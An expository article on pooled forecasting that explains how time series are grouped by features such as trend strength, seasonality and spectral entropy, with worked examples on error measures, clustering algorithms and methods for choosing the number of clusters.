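# Grouping Time Series by Their Features for Pooled Forecasting

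## Pooled forecasting and the question of which series to train together

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales of one product. Forecasting it means estimating its future values, usually from its past ones. For decades forecasters mostly fitted a separate model to each series. Many organisations now hold thousands of series, and the methods that won the large forecasting competitions of 2018 and 2020 trained models on many series at once, which forecasters call pooling. Forecasters must then decide which series should share a model, a question that hardly came up before. One answer is to measure a few properties of each series, such as how strong its trend is, sort the series into groups with similar properties, and train one model per group.

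### Local and global models

A local model is trained on a single series. A global model has a single set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fitted to many series together. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that the series share information only during training. When a global model forecasts the sales of one product, its input is still that product's own past.

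Suppose a retailer has 1,000 products and 36 months of sales for each. A simple model forecasts next month's sales as a weighted sum of the previous twelve months plus a constant, which makes 13 parameters. Each training example pairs twelve consecutive months of sales with the month that followed, so a 36-month series yields 24 examples. A local model, fitted to one series alone, therefore estimates 13 parameters from 24 examples, and because the examples overlap, they carry less information than 24 independent ones would. Much of what it learns will reflect one-off events, such as a late delivery or a competitor's closure. This is overfitting, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, argue that even basic linear models suffer from it on individual series. A small neural network with twelve inputs and 32 hidden units has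 449 parameters, and it cannot be fitted well to 24 examples without heavy restrictions.

If the analyst stacks the examples from all 1,000 products, she has 24,000 examples to estimate the same 13 parameters. The neural network now has more than 50 examples per parameter, so it is reasonable to try.

Before pooling became common, forecasters usually dealt with short series by keeping local models rigid. Exponential smoothing forecasts from an average of past values that gives recent months the most weight, and it has only a few parameters. In *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl (2017) partly attribute neural networks' long run of poor results in forecasting competitions to short series. These hold too little information for a complex model, so a simple one with sensible built-in assumptions tends to win. Waiting for the series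 to grow may not help much, since patterns change and the distant past becomes less relevant. A big company's database usually adds more series rather than longer ones.

The drawback of pooling is that the same 13 parameters must fit both the garden furniture and the printer ink. Suppose that when sales are 100 units above normal one month, half the products sell about 90 above normal the next month and the other half only about 10 above. The right multipliers are then 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second. A pooled model that uses only the last month has a single multiplier, and if the two kinds of product are equally common and equally variable, a least-squares fit sets it at 0.5. After a month 100 units above normal, its forecast is 40 units too low for the first half and 40 too high for the second. Adding another thousand products in the same proportions doesn't reduce these errors.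 A model that uses the last year of sales can do better, because those sales often show which kind of product it is. Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that some global model can always match a given set of local ones, but that model can be hard to find from limited data.

*Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues, 2020) describes the same tension in terms taken from the statisticians Gelman and Hill. A model fitted without pooling tends to overfit, while a completely pooled model may underfit, giving every series a forecast close to the average and ignoring what is particular to it. Montero-Manso and Hyndman treat local and global modelling as the ends of a single scale, on which the analyst divides the series into groups and fits one model to each group. With a thousand series, the local approach uses a thousand groups of one and the global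 approach uses one group of a thousand. Forty groups of 25 would give each of the retailer's models 600 examples, which is ample for 13 parameters but few for 449.

Forecasters were using similar series to improve their estimates before the current global models existed. Godahewa and colleagues cite Duncan, Gorr and Szczypula, who set out principles for forecasting "analogous" series in 2001. Their method, Bayesian pooling, estimates a model for a group of series that follow similar patterns over time, then blends its parameters with those of each series' own model. Blending most helps a volatile series with a few extreme observations, because its own history is a poor guide. In *Forecasting Short Seasonal Time Series Using Aggregate and Analogous Series*, Leonard (2007) similarly advised practitioners to supplement a product's short history with the histories of analogous products and of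 the product total to which it belongs, though someone still has to decide which products are analogous.

### Four ways to form groups

The simplest method is to group series by existing labels. A retailer can pool by product category or region, and a weather service can pool nearby stations. Series from the M3 forecasting competition come with labels such as "industry", "finance" and "demographic", and Godahewa and colleagues trained one global model per label for comparison. Such groups are easy to explain to a manager. But a label records where a series came from, and two products in the same category can have quite different sales patterns. Many databases also lack useful labels.

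An analyst can instead compare the raw series point by point and group those that are close together. The simplest distance sums the month-by-month differences between two series. Dynamic time warping, which Godahewa and colleagues used, first stretches and compresses the time axis so that similar shapes line up even when one is ahead of the other. The choice of distance matters a great deal. Bandara and colleagues note that a distance has to handle noise and series that differ in length, scale and dynamics. They add that many of these distances mostly capture shape, and that the resulting groups can be hard to interpret.

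Bandara and colleagues preferred to group series by their features. A feature is a single number that summarises one property of a whole series, such as the strength of its seasonal pattern. They computed 18 features for each series, so that every series became a point in an 18-dimensional space whatever its length, and then ran an ordinary clustering algorithm on the points. Missing or noisy observations affect this method less than they affect a point-by-point comparison, and an analyst can see from the features why two series were grouped together. How well the method works depends on which features are chosen.

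The remaining methods use models to group series. Some assume that a small number of underlying processes generated the data and try to match each series to its process. Others group series by forecast error. Slawek Smyl's winning entry in the M4 competition included such a procedure, called an ensemble of specialists. It assigns series at random to several global models, checks which models forecast each series best on held-back data, retrains each model on the series that suit it, and repeats until the average error stops improving. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (2023) builds a clustering method on the same general idea. Error-based methods group series by forecast accuracy, which is what the forecaster cares about. However, they take more computation, since the analyst must train models to find the groups, and they need held-back data,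 which is hard to set aside when a series is short.

### Measuring the error

Comparing these approaches takes an error measure that works across products selling ten units a month and products selling ten thousand. Two are standard in this literature. Write $Y_t$ for the actual value in month $t$ and $F_t$ for the forecast, and suppose that the training data end at month $n$ and the test covers the next $h$ months. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, is

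$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{100\%}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}\frac{|F_t-Y_t|}{(|Y_t|+|F_t|)/2}.$$

If actual sales are 100 and the forecast is 120, the error is 20 divided by 110, or 18.2%. If the forecast is 80, the error is 20 divided by 90, or 22.2%. Despite being called symmetric, the measure penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that it can favour models that forecast slightly too high. It also works poorly when actual sales are near zero. If a product sells nothing in some month, any forecast above zero gets the maximum error of 200%, whether it was one unit or a thousand.

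The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, comes from Hyndman and Koehler, who proposed it in 2006 in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. It divides the average error by the average error of a naive forecast on the training data:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|F_t-Y_t|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|Y_t-Y_{t-m}|}.$$

Here $m$ is the length of the season, 12 for monthly data, so the naive forecast repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. For series without a season, $m$ is 1 and the naive forecast repeats the last value. If a model misses by 15 units on average and the naive forecast missed by 20 on the training data, MASE is 0.75. Montero-Manso and Hyndman prefer MASE to sMAPE because it rarely involves dividing by zero, and because an analyst can divide each series by its MASE denominator before pooling. Training to reduce absolute error then reduces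 MASE directly.

A model can be useful even if its MASE is above 1. When $m$ is 1, the denominator measures the error of forecasts one step ahead, while the model may have been forecasting 18 months ahead, which is harder. For the same reason, Hewamalage and colleagues advise against comparing MASE values between datasets with different horizons.

Both formulas give one number per series, so a study has to summarise thousands of them. A few very large errors can raise the mean but barely affect the median, so a grouping that improves a handful of very badly forecast series could lower the mean error and leave the median unchanged. The M4 competition used both sMAPE and MASE. Cerqueira (2025) notes in *ModelRadar* that there is still no consensus on the best measure, although with a large enough sample most measures rank the same method first.

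### Test designs and data

In a fixed-origin test, the researcher picks one cut-off date, trains on everything before it and scores the forecasts for the period after it. This is quick, and it suits competitions because the organisers can keep the test period secret. But the results depend on a single period. All of the retailer's series end in the same month, so one strange Christmas would affect every result. Hewamalage and colleagues think a fixed origin may be enough for competition data such as M3 and M4, whose series do not share calendar dates, but they generally favour a rolling origin elsewhere. In a rolling-origin test, the researcher moves the cut-off forward several times and scores new forecasts each time, either retraining the model or just feeding it the new data. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026) gives a current example on the M5 data, with three cut-offs, a new model trained at each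 one, and non-overlapping test periods of 28 days.

Grouping can leak test data into the evaluation. If an analyst computes features or distances on complete series, including the test months, those months influence which series train together, even if no model is trained on them. The pseudocode published by Godahewa and colleagues passes "full-length" series to the clustering step, which leaves some doubt about whether they excluded the test period. Their study and that of Bandara and colleagues both evaluate forecasts on a single stretch at the end of each series, so neither can show whether a grouping that helped in one period would have helped in the next.

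Most of the evidence on pooling comes from a few public competitions:

- CIF2016 has 72 monthly series, of which 24 come from banking and 48 are artificial, with forecasts due 6 or 12 months ahead.
- NN5 has 111 series of daily withdrawals from British cash machines over two years, with a horizon of 56 days.
- M3 has 3,003 series from business, economics and demography, and 1,428 of them are monthly.
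- M4 is a much larger collection of the same general kind, with 100,000 series, 48,000 of them monthly.
- M5 has daily sales from the retailer Walmart, arranged as 42,840 series at twelve levels, from single products up to the overall total.

Researchers do not agree on how mixed these collections are. Bandara and colleagues chose CIF2016 and NN5 because they saw each as a set of similar series from one domain, unlike M3. Montero-Manso and Hyndman describe NN5 as homogeneous in the type of data but heterogeneous in its patterns. The NN5 series all record the same thing at cash machines, but that does not mean one forecasting function suits them all. In CIF2016, two thirds of the series are computer-generated rather than real banking data.

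### Three positions

Bandara and colleagues argue that disparate series can harm a pooled model, and they propose clustering the series by their features and training a separate global model on each cluster. Montero-Manso and Hyndman argue for training one model on all the series. They say that a global model doesn't require the series to be alike, and that if a single model is too simple for a varied collection, the analyst can make it more flexible. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* agrees that global models perform very well, but argues that a single one ignores groups of series with their own prediction patterns. It looks for those groups using forecast accuracy instead of descriptive features.

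Researchers disagree about whether features describe what a model has to learn. Two products with the same strength of trend and seasonality can still need different forecasting functions, and products that differ on these features may be well served by the same one. They also disagree about group size, because the series in a smaller group can be more alike but give the model fewer examples. When grouping does reduce the error, the cause is disputed. Forty models have forty times as many parameters as one model of the same design, and that flexibility might help however the analyst chose the groups. Montero-Manso and Hyndman split series into groups at random and found that even this can improve accuracy.

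## How trend, seasonality, entropy and other features are measured

### Strength of trend and seasonality

Several of the most common features come from a decomposition, which splits a series into a slow-moving trend $T$, a repeating seasonal part $S$ and a remainder $R$ that holds everything else:

$$Y_t = T_t + S_t + R_t.$$

The usual method is STL (seasonal-trend decomposition using loess), which Robert Cleveland and colleagues published in 1990. Loess is a smoother that fits a small weighted regression around each point. With monthly data, STL smooths the Januaries across the years, then the Februaries, and so on, to get a first estimate of the seasonal pattern. It subtracts that pattern from the data and smooths the result to estimate the trend. It then subtracts the trend from the original data, estimates the seasonal pattern again, and repeats the process a few times. R's *stl* function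 has an optional outer loop that gives outlying months less weight, so that one unusual December does not distort the rest.

The strength of trend, $F_T$, and the strength of seasonality, $F_S$, compare the remainder with each component in turn:

$$F_T=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(T+R)}\right),\qquad F_S=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(S+R)}\right).$$

Suppose the remainder of a product's time series has a variance of 4 and the trend plus remainder has a variance of 20. The strength of trend is then 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. If the seasonal component plus remainder has a variance of 5, the strength of seasonality is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2.

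The first formula leaves out the seasonal part because large seasonal swings would otherwise hide the trend. If the same product had seasonal swings with a variance of 100, its trend would account for only about 13% of the total variance, but its strength of trend would still be 0.8. The maximum is needed because STL's estimated components can be correlated. When the trend and remainder partly cancel out, their sum can vary less than the remainder alone, which makes the ratio greater than 1.

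The monthly number of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, a standard teaching example, grew steadily and peaked every summer. The series has a trend strength of 0.99 and a seasonal strength of 0.94, according to the documentation of *tsfeatures*, an R package for computing features.

Neither number measures direction or timing. A product in steady decline can have the same strength of trend as one in steady growth, and sunscreen can have the same strength of seasonality as ski gloves. For timing, *tsfeatures* also reports the months in which the seasonal part is highest and lowest, which are July (coded as 7) and November (11) for the airline series. Clustering methods that use ordinary distances then treat a December peak (12) and a January peak (1) as being as far apart as possible, even though the months are adjacent.

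The results also depend on settings such as STL's seasonal window, which controls how many years of Januaries influence the estimate for any one January. A narrow window lets the seasonal pattern follow the data closely, which usually shrinks the remainder and so raises the measured strength. The *tsfeatures* documentation gives a window of 21, while R Documentation's *STL features*, which covers the newer feasts package, lists a default of 11. The 2023 code for the relevant *tsfeatures* function, Hyndman's *Strength of trend and seasonality of a time series*, sets no window and uses another package's default. An analyst who mixes values from two packages, or from two versions of one package, could see differences between series that come only from the software.

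STL also adds its components together, so it suits series whose seasonal swings stay about the same size. In the airline series, however, the summer peaks grew with traffic. *Dimension Reduction for Clustering Time Series Using Global Characteristics* (Wang, Smith and Hyndman, 2005) handles such series by first applying a Box-Cox transformation, a family that includes the logarithm. On a log scale, a 20% summer rise is the same size every year.

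### Spectral entropy

An analyst can also describe a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The spectrum gives the share of the variance that each frequency contributes. Ice cream sales have a large share at one cycle per year, while pure noise has about the same share everywhere. If $p_i$ is the share at frequency $i$ and there are $k$ frequencies, the normalised spectral entropy is

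$$H=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i}{\log k}.$$

If four frequencies each have 0.25 of the variance, the numerator is log 4 and $H$ is 1. If their shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the numerator in natural logarithms is 0.138 + 3 × 0.150, or about 0.588. Dividing by log 4 (1.386) gives an $H$ of 0.42. If one frequency has all the variance, $H$ is 0. The airline series has an $H$ of 0.30 in *tsfeatures*.

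Forecasters often take low entropy to mean that a series is easier to forecast. Goerg (2012), in *Forecastable Component Analysis (ForeCA)*, defines forecastability as 1 − $H$ and supports this with the example of a series that is a single regular wave of unknown frequency. A forecaster who knows the frequency and where the wave starts knows the whole future, so her uncertainty about the future comes down to uncertainty about the frequency, which entropy measures. At the other extreme, white noise has a flat spectrum, and its past values don't help a linear forecast. Goerg's measure ranks three real series in a sensible order, from least to most forecastable: daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, the growth rings of old trees, and monthly temperatures in Nottingham.

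The measure 1 − $H$ needs no forecasting model or choice of horizon, and rescaling a series does not change it. It is also quick to compute. *Time Series Forecastability Measures* (2025) gives the computing time for a series of length $n$ as order $n \log n$. *Model-agnostic predictability quantification of multivariable time series* (2026) still uses the measure for comparison, with two versions of it among six baselines.

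But the argument assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its average, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. Most sales series with a trend are not stationary, and a non-stationary series can have low entropy even when there is little for a model to learn. In a random walk, for example, each value is the last one plus an unpredictable step. The series drifts slowly, so most of its variance is at the lowest frequencies and its entropy is low, but no model can beat the naive forecast, which repeats the last value.

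Goerg also notes that the spectrum captures all the dependence in a series only if the series is Gaussian, which roughly means that all the dependence is linear. The rule $x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t)$ generates a series with an almost flat spectrum, so its entropy is close to 1, but a model with a squared term can forecast the next value exactly. This matters for pooling because many global models are neural networks, which can learn such rules.

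A perfectly regular seasonal pattern can have a higher spectral entropy if it isn't smooth. For example, a Christmas product might sell the same amount every December and nothing in other months. Because the spike is sharp, its variance is spread over six frequencies, from one to six cycles per year. Over ten years of monthly data, its entropy is about 0.43, compared with 0 for a smooth yearly wave, even though both are equally easy to forecast.

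### The other features in the usual set

Bandara and colleagues' 18 features include the strengths of trend and seasonality, the peak and trough of the seasonal pattern, and spectral entropy. They also include the mean and variance of each series. On raw sales data, these two mostly reflect how much a product sells, so grouping by them could put all the bestsellers together. If the analyst first standardises every series to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, both features are the same for every product and have no effect on the grouping.

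The table below covers ten more features, with values for the airline series from the *tsfeatures* documentation or its code. The last of the 18 listed features is the date of the largest Kullback-Leibler shift.

| What it captures | Feature | Calculation | Airline series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the recent past | First autocorrelation | Correlation between each month and the next | 0.95 |
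| Shape of the trend | Linearity | Coefficient of the straight-line term in a quadratic curve fitted to the trend | 11.0 |
| | Curvature | Coefficient of the squared term in the same curve | 1.09 |
| Uneven variation | Lumpiness | Variance within each year, then the variance of those yearly figures | 0.019 |
| | Spikiness | Variance of the remainder with each month left out in turn, then the variance of those figures | 0.000000015 |
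| Sudden change | Level shift | Largest difference in mean between one 12-month window and the next | 54.5 |
| | Variance change | Largest difference in variance between one window and the next | 2,342 |
| | Kullback-Leibler shift | Largest change in the distance between the distributions in neighbouring windows | 0.12 |
| Movement up and down | Flat spots | Longest run within one of ten equal bands of values | 18 |
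| | Crossing points | Number of times the series crosses its median | 7 |

The formula for the first autocorrelation, which López-Oriona and Sun (2026), in *Amortized Neural Clustering of Time Series based on Statistical Features*, give in a general version for any lag, is

$$\hat\rho(1)=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(Y_{t+1}-\bar Y)(Y_t-\bar Y)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(Y_t-\bar Y)^2},$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average of the series. This feature is close to what some models have to learn. In the earlier example, half the retailer's products kept 90% of an unusually good month's gain the next month, and the other half kept 10%. Their first autocorrelations would be about 0.9 and 0.1, so this one feature would separate them. In a series with a trend, however, it mostly picks up the trend. The airline series has a first autocorrelation of 0.95, but the figure for its remainder is 0.51, and for its month-to-month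 changes it is 0.30.

Linearity has a sign, so unlike strength of trend it separates growth from decline. The package's series of accidental deaths in the United States has a linearity of −2.12. But linearity depends on the scale of the data: for the airline series it is 1,325 on the raw numbers and 11.0 once the series is standardised. It also depends on the length of the series. Because of the way R scales the terms of the curve, a standardised series that rises in a perfectly straight line has a linearity of $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is about 12 for 144 months and about 6 for 36 months. An old product and a new one could therefore have very different linearities even if both grew in a perfectly straight line.

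Spikiness detects an extreme month because leaving that month out lowers the variance a lot, while leaving out any other month barely changes it. Lumpiness finds series that are calm in some years and volatile in others. Bandara and colleagues describe it as changing variance in the remainder, but Earo Wang and Hyndman's code computes it on the whole standardised series, including the seasonal pattern.

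A series can have a large level shift without a sudden jump. The airline series scores 54.5 because its average monthly traffic rose by 54,500 passengers from one twelve-month stretch to the next, and its ordinary growth was enough to produce that increase.

The Kullback-Leibler shift compares the whole distribution of values in two consecutive windows. If $p$ describes the values in the first window and $q$ those in the second, the divergence between them is $\sum p\log(p/q)$, which is 0 when they match. If half the months are good in the first window and 90% are good in the second, the divergence is 0.51. The code slides the two windows along the series and reports the largest increase in the divergence from one position to the next. This feature can detect a change in the distribution's shape even when the mean and variance stay the same.

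Crossing points and flat spots are simple counts. The airline series crosses its median 7 times in 144 months, because it was mostly below the median in the early years and above it later. Pure noise of the same length would cross its median about 72 times.

### Where these feature sets came from

Researchers devised these features for purposes other than pooled forecasting. Wang and colleagues wanted to cluster long series with missing values and unequal lengths. In 2005 they used 15 measures, nine computed on the original series and six after removing trend and seasonality. They converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the constants so that 90% of pure-noise series would score below 0.10 and a well-known benchmark series would score 0.9. They tested the method on 14 series of 1,000 points each. From the plots, they judged their clusters more intuitive than those from raw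 data points, but they did not test whether the clusters improved forecasts.

The standard reference, *Characteristic-Based Clustering for Time Series Data* (Wang, Smith and Hyndman, 2006), uses nine characteristics: trend, seasonality, periodicity, serial correlation, skewness, kurtosis, nonlinearity, self-similarity and chaos. It also describes a search for the best subset to cluster on. Hyndman later posted updated code in *Measuring time series characteristics* (2012), called it "far from perfect" and doubted that kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values are, was useful. The code mistakenly overwrites the standard deviation with the skewness and then divides by it to get the kurtosis, which probably explains why the example series, Australian gas production, gets the maximum kurtosis score of 1.0000.

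Bandara and colleagues took their 18 features from *Large-scale unusual time series detection*, a 2015 paper by Hyndman, Wang and Laptev on finding odd series among measurements from Yahoo's servers. That purpose helps explain why the set has so many features for spikes, level shifts and changes in variance, which are signs of a malfunctioning server. These features may or may not also indicate that a product needs a different forecasting model.

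*tsfeatures* collects features from the 2015 paper and later work. Its current version, 1.2.0.0, also lets users add their own functions. It suits business data because it has separate features for trend and seasonality, and most results are easy to explain.

The opposite approach is to compute as many features as possible. Fulcher and Jones built a library, now called hctsa, that can compute thousands of features from one series. Bandara and colleagues put the number at over 9,000 and thought that many impractical for their purpose. The NN5 dataset has only 111 series, so there would be more than 80 times as many features as series. Many of these features also overlap. If several hundred measure autocorrelation in slightly different ways, autocorrelation will dominate any simple distance between series.

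Lubba and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with catch22, a set of 22 features from the same library. They picked features that classified series well across 93 datasets and did not duplicate one another. The set is small and fast, but they chose it to distinguish classes, such as types of heartbeat or movement, and not for forecasting. One of its features detects a repeating period, but none is a direct equivalent of strength of trend or seasonality. For monthly retail data, *tsfeatures* seems the more natural starting point. López-Oriona and Sun point out that choosing features is hard in general, because the right ones depend on the field and on what the clusters are for.

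Large automatic feature sets can also produce infinite or inconsistent values. *tsfeatures* includes 16 features from hctsa, and one of them, a measure of irregularity called sample entropy, is infinite for the airline series. Another uses randomly chosen segments of the series, and the package's documentation lists its value as both 13.88 and 12.88 for the same data.

### Short series and series with many zeros

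STL needs more than two full seasonal periods, so the R Project code stops with an error if a monthly series has 24 values or fewer. Hyndman (2018) explains that the usual methods estimate a separate effect for each month of the year, and with only one January there is no way to tell a January effect from noise. His workaround for shorter series is a regression that assumes a smooth seasonal pattern, which would flatten a sharp December peak.

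The retailer's 36 months of data are enough for STL, but the 18 months available for a newer product are not. *tsfeatures* then gives a warning, treats the series as non-seasonal and returns no strength of seasonality. If the analyst replaces the missing value with zero, as the documentation does for series that really are non-seasonal, a new sunscreen will look like a product with no season. Other features also have defaults for short series. Earo Wang and Hyndman's code sets lumpiness to 0 for a monthly series shorter than two years, the same value as for a series whose variance never changes, and leaves the Kullback-Leibler shift missing for series of two years or less.

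Features can be badly off when a series is barely long enough to compute them. Suppose an analyst estimates the seasonal pattern by averaging the values for each calendar month. In 36 months of pure noise, each average uses only three values, so some months will be higher than others by chance. The measured strength of seasonality will average about 0.31 (11/35), although there is no seasonality. With ten years of noise, it falls to about 0.09 (11/119). A flexible STL window would make the problem worse.

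Estimated entropy also depends on the length of the series. Goerg warns that the raw periodogram is a poor estimate of the spectrum because its value at each frequency stays noisy however long the series is. Pure noise should have an entropy of 1, but with the raw periodogram it averages about 0.86 for 36 observations and 0.93 for 1,000. Goerg reduces the noise in the estimate by averaging the spectrum over overlapping segments of the series, which is harder with only three years of data.

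The estimated first autocorrelation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the true value is near zero, or about 0.17 for 36 months of data. The retailer could still distinguish products at 0.9 from products at 0.1, but would often confuse 0.3 with 0.1. López-Oriona and Sun assume that their features can separate different processes only when the series are long enough. Several features also shift with series length, so grouping a database of old and new products by these features may partly sort them by age.

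Intermittent series, which are zero in most periods, cause further problems. Sales of spare parts and slow-selling products are often intermittent, as are many of the product-level series in M5. Their median is zero, so the number of crossing points is just the number of times the product switches between selling and not selling. A single order can completely change the flat spots. Suppose a spare part sells between 0 and 3 units a month for three years, except for an order of 40 in month 30. The ten bands are then about 4 units wide, so every other month falls in the lowest band and the longest flat spot is 29 months. Without that order, the bands would be 0.3 units wide, and the longest flat spot would be the longest run of months with the same sales.

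The decomposition is unreliable for such series too. STL may treat a few chance sales in April as a seasonal pattern, and its option for giving outliers less weight may discount the sales themselves. *tsfeatures* can calculate the proportion of zeros, so an analyst could group the sparse series separately, but would have to choose the cutoff.

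## The case for training one model per feature group

Bandara and colleagues accept that pooling works. They used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. LSTMs trained across all the series in a database had recently beaten the best methods that model one series at a time. But they argue that a shared network can lose accuracy when the database mixes different kinds of series, and that forecasters who want a fully automatic system therefore need to build in some notion of similarity between series.

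### Why grouping by features might help

In the earlier example, a simple pooled model fitted one multiplier that was wrong for both kinds of product. A more flexible network might distinguish the two kinds by their recent sales.

A product's recent sales are noisy evidence of its type. If the network's input is the last 15 months, it has to identify the type of product and forecast its sales from the same 15 numbers. An analyst who computes features can use the product's whole history. With 15 months of data, the standard error of a first autocorrelation near zero is about 0.26, and with ten years it is about 0.09. An LSTM can carry information forward from earlier months, but only if it has learned which information to keep. If the products are grouped beforehand, each network has fewer patterns to learn, so a smaller network trained on fewer examples may be enough.

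Features also have practical advantages over the other ways of grouping. No one has to label the products or look at a thousand plots. When a new product has enough history, software can compute its features and place it in the nearest group without retraining anything. The analyst can also describe a group in ordinary language, such as "products with steady growth and little noise", and a manager can judge whether that makes sense.

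*Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) uses the same reasoning. It presents one model per cluster of electricity series as a compromise between one model per series and a single model for all of them, but adds that the result depends on the modelling technique.

### From raw series to forecasts

Bandara and colleagues group the series by the 18 features, using a clustering program called Snob. They then prepare the data and train one LSTM for each group.

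They first take the logarithm of every series so that equal percentage changes count equally. If a series contains zeros, they add 1 to its values beforehand. They then estimate the seasonal pattern with STL and subtract it, so the network does not have to learn it.

Next, a moving window cuts each series into training examples. Each window has an input part and an output part. The output part is as long as the forecast horizon, so the network forecasts all the months at once. With 15 months of input and 12 of output, a 36-month series yields ten overlapping examples, and the retailer's 1,000 products yield 10,000. Within each window, the method subtracts the trend's value at the end of the input, which puts large and small products on the same level.

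Suppose a product sold 200 units in December. The logarithm of 200 is 5.30. If the product's sales normally double in December, the seasonal part is 0.69, and removing it leaves 4.61. If the trend at the end of the input is 4.50, the network receives the difference, 0.11. The analyst reverses these steps to turn an output into a forecast. If the network's output for the following December is 0.05, adding 4.50 and 0.69 gives 5.24, the logarithm of 189 units.

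This preparation removes some of the differences that the features measure. Two products that differ only in sales volume, or only in the month when sales peak, give the network almost the same inputs. But the 18 features include the mean, the strength of seasonality, and the peak and trough of the seasonal pattern. Clustering on these could separate such products, and each network would then have fewer examples and no easier task. Godahewa and colleagues later used 15 features, dropping the three seasonal ones but keeping the mean.

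### K-means and the scale of the features

Bandara and colleagues used Snob in the preprint, but K-means is the most common clustering algorithm and makes a useful comparison. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm looks for $k$ centres that minimise the sum of squared errors,

$$\text{SSE}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{c}\lVert x_i-c\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the list of features for series $i$ and $c$ runs over the centres. The algorithm assigns each series to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its series, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

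In a simple example, four products have trend strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the algorithm starts with centres at 0.1 and 0.2. In the first round, the second centre gets the products at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 and moves to their mean, 0.63. The product at 0.2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches. The centres move to 0.15 and 0.85, and the algorithm stops with 0.1 and 0.2 in one group and 0.8 and 0.9 in the other.

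With many features, K-means can stop at a poor solution, and the solution it reaches depends on where the centres start, so analysts usually run it several times. A variant called K-means++, which Godahewa and colleagues also used, spreads out the starting centres.

K-means is also very sensitive to units. The airline series has a variance change of 2,342 and a trend strength of 0.99. If two series differ by 100 in variance change and 0.5 in trend strength, those differences add 10,000 and 0.25 to their squared distance, so K-means would group the series almost entirely by variance change. The usual remedy is to rescale every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

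Rescaling assumes that every feature matters equally, which may not be true. In a series with a strong trend, the first autocorrelation is high and the number of crossing points is low, so the trend counts several times over. With a skewed feature such as spikiness, one product with a huge spike can still lie far from all the others after rescaling. K-means may then give it a cluster of its own, and a network trained on that cluster would be a local model.

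K-medoids is less sensitive to such outliers. It uses an actual series as the centre of each cluster and can minimise ordinary distances instead of squared ones. DBScan forms clusters from dense regions and labels isolated points as noise, which is awkward for forecasting because the series labelled as noise need forecasts too.

K-means on features has become a standard baseline. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses it on traffic data, where grouping by validation error helped more often than k-means did.

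### Choosing the number of clusters

We can't choose $k$ by minimising the SSE, because adding a centre always lowers it until every series has its own. The elbow rule is to plot the SSE against $k$ and pick the point where the curve bends from steep to shallow. The idea is that separating real groups reduces the SSE a lot, while splitting a real group in two reduces it only a little. Godahewa and colleagues used this rule for some of their models.

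The SSE curve bends even when the data have no groups. If values are spread evenly along a line and the SSE is 100 with one cluster, it falls to 25 with two, 11 with three and 6 with four. An analyst would probably choose two or three clusters from that curve. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) shows nearly identical curves for three clear clusters, for evenly spread points and for a single round cloud. The apparent elbow can also move when the analyst stretches an axis or tries a larger range of $k$. On artificial data with 25 true clusters, eight formal versions of the elbow rule gave cluster counts from 3 to 38.

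X-means, which Pelleg and Moore proposed in 2000, replaces the visual judgement with a penalty. It starts with a few clusters, tries splitting each one in two, and keeps a split if it improves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\text{BIC}=\ln L-\frac{p}{2}\ln N.$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the data given the clusters, $p$ is the number of parameters and $N$ is the number of series. With 18 features, an extra cluster adds 19 parameters, 18 for the position of its centre and one for its share of the series. For 57 series, the penalty is 9.5 times ln 57, or about 38. The likelihood also includes the probability of each series belonging to its half. With both included, splitting one cluster into equal halves must reduce the SSE by about 14% to be worthwhile. Splitting a perfectly round cloud in half reduces the SSE by only about 3.5%, or somewhat more in a sample this small, so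 X-means should not split it.

However, the number of clusters chosen can depend on which version of the BIC formula is used. Schubert found that, on evenly spread data, the formula published with X-means chose 9 clusters when the search was capped at 10, and 25 when it was capped at 25. A corrected formula chose one cluster both times.

Snob, which Chris Wallace and David Boulton devised in 1968, also balances fit against complexity. It treats clustering as a problem of data compression. Imagine sending someone the features of every series in a message with two parts. The first part describes the clusters, including how many there are, how common each one is, and the mean and spread of each feature within it. The second part gives the features themselves, in a code based on that description. The best clustering is the one with the shortest total message, whose length in bits is

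$$-\log_2 P(\text{clusters})-\log_2 P(\text{data}\mid\text{clusters}).$$

Half of the retailer's products have autocorrelations near 0.9 and half near 0.1. If the standard deviation within each half is 0.05, the standard deviation across all products is about 0.4. Using two clusters then saves about 3 bits per product, since the spread is eight times smaller and $\log_2 8$ is 3. Stating which cluster a product belongs to takes 1 bit, so the net saving over 1,000 products is about 2,000 bits, far more than the few dozen bits needed to describe the second cluster. If the standard deviation within each half were 0.25, the overall figure would be about 0.47, and two clusters would save about 0.9 bits per product. That is less than the 1 bit needed for the label, so in this simple version a single cluster would give the shorter message.

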